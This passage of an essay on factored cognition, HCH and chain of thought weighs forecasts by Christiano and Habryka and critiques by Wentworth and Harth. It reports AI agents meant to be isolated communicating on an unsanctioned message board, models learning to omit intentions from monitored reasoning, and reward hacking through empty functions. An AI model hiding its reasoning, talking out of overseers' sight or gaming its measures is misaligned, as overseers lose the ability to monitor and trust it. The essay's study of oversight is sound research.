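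Davies and Bearman also warn that penalising particular content in the chain during training may teach a model to leave out its intentions without changing what it does. This makes process supervision riskier than it looked in the original proposals. Marking a wrong sum as wrong is probably harmless, since the model can only improve its score by getting the sum right, but a model penalised for stating an intention can also improve its score by no longer stating it. A developer who wants to use the chain as evidence therefore has a reason to leave some of it out of the reward.

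### Whether separate contexts are really separate

Explicit decomposition makes reasoning easier to check because the agents have to exchange messages. Even if each agent reasoned without writing anything down, a monitor could read the subquestions and answers. This works only if the agents exchange no messages other than those the system records.

OpenAI's agents broke that condition in 2026. OpenAI says that agents are meant to remain isolated from one another in most of its training and evaluation settings. In August, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a report on the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if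 it had been running.

The same failure would undermine a factored evaluation, though these agents weren't part of one. A subagent that has read other agents' messages may know about the hint or the applicant's gender after all. Votes also lose much of their value if the voters have conferred.

Ought had a milder version of this problem because some of its human participants judged several steps of the same argument. It scheduled participants to avoid this where it could, asked whether they had seen other steps, and excluded the judgements of those who had. With software, a developer can restrict and record what each call reads and sends, and should check those records before treating the answers as independent.

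## Arguments about what chain of thought shows for amplification schemes

Separate contexts can help oversight only if developers build systems that use them. In the summer of 2023, before anyone had released a model trained to reason at length, Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether developers would build such systems.

The exchange began with Christiano's post on that forum, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He argued that agents built from language models are an unusually safe route to powerful AI if people can understand each call's task and the messages between calls. At every step, such an agent does what it expects a person to approve of. Developers can also reach a given level of capability with a weaker model, which Christiano thought was less likely to be deceptively aligned, that is, to behave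 well in training while pursuing other aims. He traced the idea to his writing from 2015 and 2016, which already described models using both chain of thought and task decomposition to solve harder problems.

Habryka replied that few real systems fitted this description. He said that Auto-GPT, a popular program that had a model set itself subtasks, didn't work, and that he saw little benefit from decomposition on almost any task. He expected developers to train agents end to end by reinforcement learning in complicated, game-like environments, which would move planning inside the model. Better agents would then bring none of the transparency Christiano hoped for.

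### Scoring the forecasts

Christiano wrongly guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make at most a marginal difference, probably smaller than that of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made early chatbots helpful. In 2025, DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised the AIME score of R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, from about 16% to over 70%. Rewarding a chain of thought only for its final answer is surely the same kind of optimisation, even if "end-to-end" meant training whole agents on long tasks.

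Habryka was right that this training would increase and matter a great deal, but the first large gains came from maths and code with checkable answers rather than from games. He also thought that training models to give short replies would make them plan internally rather than in text, but reasoning models write far more than earlier models.

Christiano also predicted that models trained this way would still use "superficially human-comprehensible reasoning steps", split tasks into pieces people can understand, and use tools through human interfaces. This has mostly held so far. In the port of Bun, for example, Claude's workflows assigned files and failing tests much as a human manager might. But "superficially" makes the forecast easy to satisfy, since a chain of thought can be readable and still leave out what determined the answer.

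He expected a growing gap between answering at once and using a chain of thought, tools or decomposition. The addition tests by Sinha and colleagues showed that he was right about long tasks. He added that models would learn to answer any fixed set of questions directly, so whether the gap grows depends on whether the questions stay the same or get harder. The forecast also groups three methods together, so it could come true without decomposition contributing anything.

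Christiano's most specific forecast was a 50% chance that context-hiding decomposition would clearly help, and by about as much as a chain of thought does. This hasn't happened for questions that fit easily in one context. Tran and Kiela found that dividing the question usually lowered accuracy at equal thinking budgets. For inputs that a model must interpret line by line, recursive language models improved results as much as a chain of thought does, although much of the improvement came from running code. Christiano said in the same discussion that he had no strong view about complex decompositions unless context length was a serious limitation, and they have helped most in cases with that limitation.

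The forecast has no date, tasks or budget, and it is unclear whether decomposition should replace chain of thought or add to it. I would score it as false for ordinary questions and true for some long inputs. Because the forecast was 50%, its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, is 0.25 whether it is scored as true or false, which is neither very good nor very bad.

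Habryka said he knew of no task, apart from extremely contrived ones, where handing a subproblem to a separate process beat good prompting. Another commenter suggested Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code. Its developers had shown that several components around the model mattered. The commenter added that because training is expensive, somebody will often get a task working with such scaffolding before anyone trains a model to do it alone. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that it reflected a difference in access, since outsiders can write scaffolding but can't retrain a leading model. He thought OpenAI would mostly use reinforcement learning and add a little scaffolding.

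Habryka's claim was about the evidence in 2023, so later systems can't refute it. Some experiments from 2022, such as the letter-joining tests, already counted against it, but he could reasonably have called those contrived. His scepticism was a good guide to later results on short questions but a poor one on long inputs.

Finally, Habryka expected that as models improved, chains of thought would become less faithful and internal processes would take over their role. The first part is hard to judge because faithfulness tests give very different figures, though the developers' recent reports that monitoring is getting harder are consistent with it. The second part hasn't happened, as far as outsiders can tell. A later commenter called the forecast largely falsified, arguing that transformers struggle to combine even two facts without writing anything down. Habryka answered that models need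 a visible chain only for problems at the edge of their ability and can solve the others internally. If that is what he meant, he and Christiano hardly disagree on this point.

### Wentworth's case against dividing thought

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, attacked the underlying idea in 2022, in a post he presented as an uncharitable rant rather than his considered view. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. Its members are imitations of people, and he thought anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen employees knew how badly people divide up cognitive work. He argued that good intentions don't solve this, because most real bureaucrats are decent people trying to help.

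In one of Wentworth's examples, a business owner who doesn't know the law works on a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. Wentworth expected them to write a worse contract than an owner with legal training would write alone, even though people have had good reason to solve this problem for centuries. He therefore expected little from sandwiching, a type of experiment in which a non-expert works with a model that knows more about the subject and tries to match an expert.

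Wentworth also cited the programmers' relay. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one player would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. This evidence is anecdotal, and the experiment had no proper comparison with people working alone.

An engineer who agreed with Wentworth gave a better account of what goes wrong. In his experience, ten people designing a device had to keep explaining things to one another, because the best solution to a laser problem might be a different algorithm. He thought the project would collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

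Wentworth accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide work well. But a plan to align AI through decomposition requires dividing nearly every problem that comes up, then the subproblems, and so on. A single piece that nobody can divide or solve may block the whole plan.

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to the forum, replied that economists attribute much of the inefficiency of organisations to their members' conflicting interests. Dai argued that copies of one person would share the same values, and that HCH has unlimited free labour to use for coordination. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who basically wanted the same thing and still had many coordination problems.

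Another commenter offered an example from a group house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another, but they spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They then agreed that each person could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. This eliminated most of the negotiation. Their interests had already been aligned, but they had lacked an easy way to tell one another how bad each risk was for them.

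Wentworth also worried that a very large tree would select for persuasive messages. Somebody far down might ignore their subquestion and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is convincing, the next person may pass it on, even if it is false. An enormous tree will produce many such messages, and those that reach the top will be the ones people found hardest to resist. This could happen even if everyone involved were honest, so it also challenges the idea that HCH is safe because people direct it.

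Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended the tree by arguing that a company has to teach its procedures to every new employee, whereas a developer can work out an elaborate protocol for one model and then run any number of copies that follow it. Wentworth accepted this point, but said that if so much depended on it, it should be central to the proposals and researchers should test it on people.

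Shah and Wentworth disagreed about the effect of size. Shah noted that a hundred rounds of iterated amplification with two subquestions per person would approximate an organisation of around 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which could use strategies that no human bureaucracy can. Wentworth replied that larger bureaucracies seem to have worse problems, and that he would need a reason to expect this to reverse at some enormous size.

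Shah had also predicted that the relay would go badly. Before anyone played, he guessed that ten-minute turns would slow work on one difficult problem more than fiftyfold, and he later said he would have been much more hopeful about 30-minute turns. Because at least one optimist had expected the relay to fail, its failure is weaker evidence against the optimists than Wentworth suggested.

The port of Bun is some evidence for Shah's argument about protocols, since 64 agents could follow the same guide. But the agents had an old program to copy, which made the job unusually similar to the production lines that Wentworth had excluded.

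### A tree of people and one long thinker

In 2021, the writer Rafael Harth compared the person at the top of an HCH tree, who has one hour, with a single person who can think about the same question for a hundred years. Many people would expect the person with a hundred years to solve extremely hard problems but would have doubts about the tree. Harth asked what could explain the difference.

A tree of people can do more thinking than one person could in a hundred years without sleep, so the difference between them isn't the amount of thinking. A hundred years is about 877,000 hours. If everyone in the tree works for an hour and asks two subquestions, a tree with 20 levels contains 2²⁰ − 1 hours of work, which is over a million.

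Like the tree, the long thinker also breaks the problem down. If you multiply 12 by 17 in your head, you may well work out 10 × 17 and 2 × 17 first. The long thinker does this constantly, and she can wait for one answer before choosing the next subquestion, as the person at the top of the tree can.

But the person at the top can only ask as many questions as fit into her hour, while the long thinker can ask herself millions. Harth thought this mattered because understanding a problem better leads to better questions. In his simple model, each answer increases a person's progress, y, by a fraction c of what she has already achieved, so after n questions

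yₙ = y₀(1 + c)ⁿ.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each answer from the tree increases the top person's understanding by half, and that she has time for 20 questions. She ends with about 3,300 times the understanding she started with. The long thinker answers her own questions, quickly and less well, so she gains only a thousandth as much from each, or 0.05%. She needs about 16,200 questions to catch up, which at one question a minute takes 270 hours, or about seven working weeks. She can then use the rest of the century to go further.

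The model favours the long thinker by assuming that her progress never levels off, although a real person might forget things or repeat earlier reasoning. It also assumes that each of the tree's answers gives a fixed benefit, but the top person could ask the tree which question to ask next, and one excellent suggestion might be worth thousands of ordinary steps. Harth doubted that this would make the tree competitive, because the top person would have to write down everything she had understood so far, and finding the right question may be about as hard as solving the problem.

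Harth's other concern was that people in the tree can communicate only through text. The long thinker remembers which approaches failed and roughly why, and she can return to something that once looked minor. Harth believed that a central concept in his own series of essays had started as a footnote, and a helper who had been asked a narrower question might never have reported it. After years of working on proofs, the long thinker may also sense which approach is promising, but she can't put that skill into a message, and a newcomer can't acquire it in an hour.

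In a stronger version of HCH, people can return to the same helper and direct others to that helper. Harth thought this would recover some of the lost context but solve few of the other problems. He gave an 85% chance that Ought would not use such a tree to solve something like the hardest exercise in a textbook, with participants who were new to the subject and had 30 minutes each. The prediction wasn't much of a test, because Ought had already moved on to other kinds of experiment.

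The tree also has advantages. If its subquestions don't depend on one another, people can work on all of them in parallel, and 20 levels of one hour each take at most about 20 hours. Each person starts fresh, while the long thinker may spend decades building on an early mistake. Other people can check an answer by working on the same subquestion. A person's values are also unlikely to change much in an hour, whereas we can't be sure what someone would want after a century of thinking alone.

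A model with a long chain of thought is only partly like the long thinker. It can reread its failed attempts while they remain in the context window, but its weights don't change as it works, so it doesn't build up skills the way she does. In iterated amplification, distillation could give the model new skills between rounds.

### What chain of thought has replaced

Habryka comes closest to the view that factored cognition has lost, although he expected end-to-end training, more than chain of thought itself, to displace it. For questions that fit in one context, the comparisons at equal compute mostly support him. But some developers, including Anthropic and Cognition, still divide work among subagents. Ought's stricter requirement that every worker do only a few minutes' work with very little context has largely disappeared. Today's subagents may run dozens of searches or translate an entire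 file, reasoning at length as they work. Chain of thought has therefore replaced the very small steps more than it has replaced decomposition.

Christiano's early plans support a different view, that chain of thought is itself a form of amplification. The model reads everything it has written so far before adding each token, like a line of workers who each read the whole file before adding a word. The final answer is often better than a direct one, which meets the first requirement of the amplification loop.

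The disagreement is over what to do with the better answers. In the 2023 discussion, Christiano said the obvious approach was to use chain of thought and decomposition to improve performance, then distil the result back into the model. For the distillation, he preferred what he called process-based reinforcement learning. In this method, an overseer scores a proposed action, perhaps after reading a justification or hearing a debate about it, and the reward doesn't depend on the results of carrying it out. He thought this was about as safe as imitation and more likely to keep up with other methods, though he saw a good chance it would still fall behind.

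Developers of reasoning models mostly rewarded outcomes, without using an overseer. One commenter pointed out that even with an overseer, a model might learn to exploit the overseer's mistakes.

Ought and Christiano also valued decomposition for oversight, which could justify it even if it made systems less capable. In the experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, separate contexts improved the results of faithfulness tests but reduced accuracy. Christiano, however, compared systems "at a fixed level of capability" and preferred agents built from weaker models. If decomposition makes the answers worse, a developer needs a stronger model to reach the same level, and Christiano's argument about deceptive alignment then counts against decomposition. The argument that people can follow the steps more easily still holds, but only if the person or model checking the steps can judge them.

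Christiano also suggested in his post that agents might become about as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared. Reward hacking is when a model scores well on a measure while defeating its purpose. He reasoned that nobody had to give such agents measurable goals. Developers have since trained and directed models with measurable goals, and the empty functions in the port of Bun were a form of reward hacking. The reviewing agents could catch these functions because each change was small enough to inspect, which is a point in favour of using decomposition for oversight.

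The case for decomposition is strongest when a task is too large for a model to handle reliably in one context. Christiano anticipated this in his remark about context length, and the best evidence for it is the results of Zhang and colleagues with recursive language models.

Even then, decomposition isn't always necessary. A single agent can continue from a summary or from the last few thousand tokens of its own reasoning, though something still has to decide what it reads next. Separate calls have a clearer advantage when nearly every line of the input matters, or when the system needs several independent attempts at each step. The length at which a task needs separate calls changes as context windows grow.

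### Whether the evidence applies to HCH itself

HCH is a definition, and its answers depend on people, so weaknesses in GPT-5 don't change what it would answer. Similarly, a malformed plan from a small model is evidence about that model. Comparisons at equal compute don't apply directly to HCH because it has no compute budget. Models' successes are no easier to apply to HCH than their failures. MAKER made a million correct moves, but its prompt contained the strategy, whereas HCH would have to find one.

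Other failures would occur no matter who did the work. In Ought's experiment with film reviews, some human judges erred because the evidence was scattered across a text they couldn't see. A careful person searching the network logs could also have left the password line out of the report. But HCH has unlimited people, and more of them could reread the logs, so a failure in a small tree can't prove that the unlimited one would fail.

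This makes the ideal very hard to test. With no limits, a tree could find a proof by trying every possible string of symbols, which is why Harth ruled out brute force. Without brute force, HCH works only if people can find good subquestions in a short time. Experiments with people provide evidence about whether they can, as do Wentworth's examples from companies, which are more relevant to this question than most results about language models. Both kinds of evidence are discouraging, but Ought's arguments had only two levels, and nobody has tested a tree of people deep enough to settle the question.

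Lost context and bad plans are fully valid objections to a practical scheme, because it has a limited budget and a particular model. But it also has a lower standard to meet, since, as one reply to Wentworth pointed out, an early tree can fail on important problems as long as the next round does better. Reasoning models have met that standard on tasks with checkable answers, but a model trained on the outcomes of its own chains doesn't approximate a tree of people. Hubinger hoped that a model approximating such a tree would be safe because people direct everything the tree does, and that hope doesn't apply to a model trained on outcomes.
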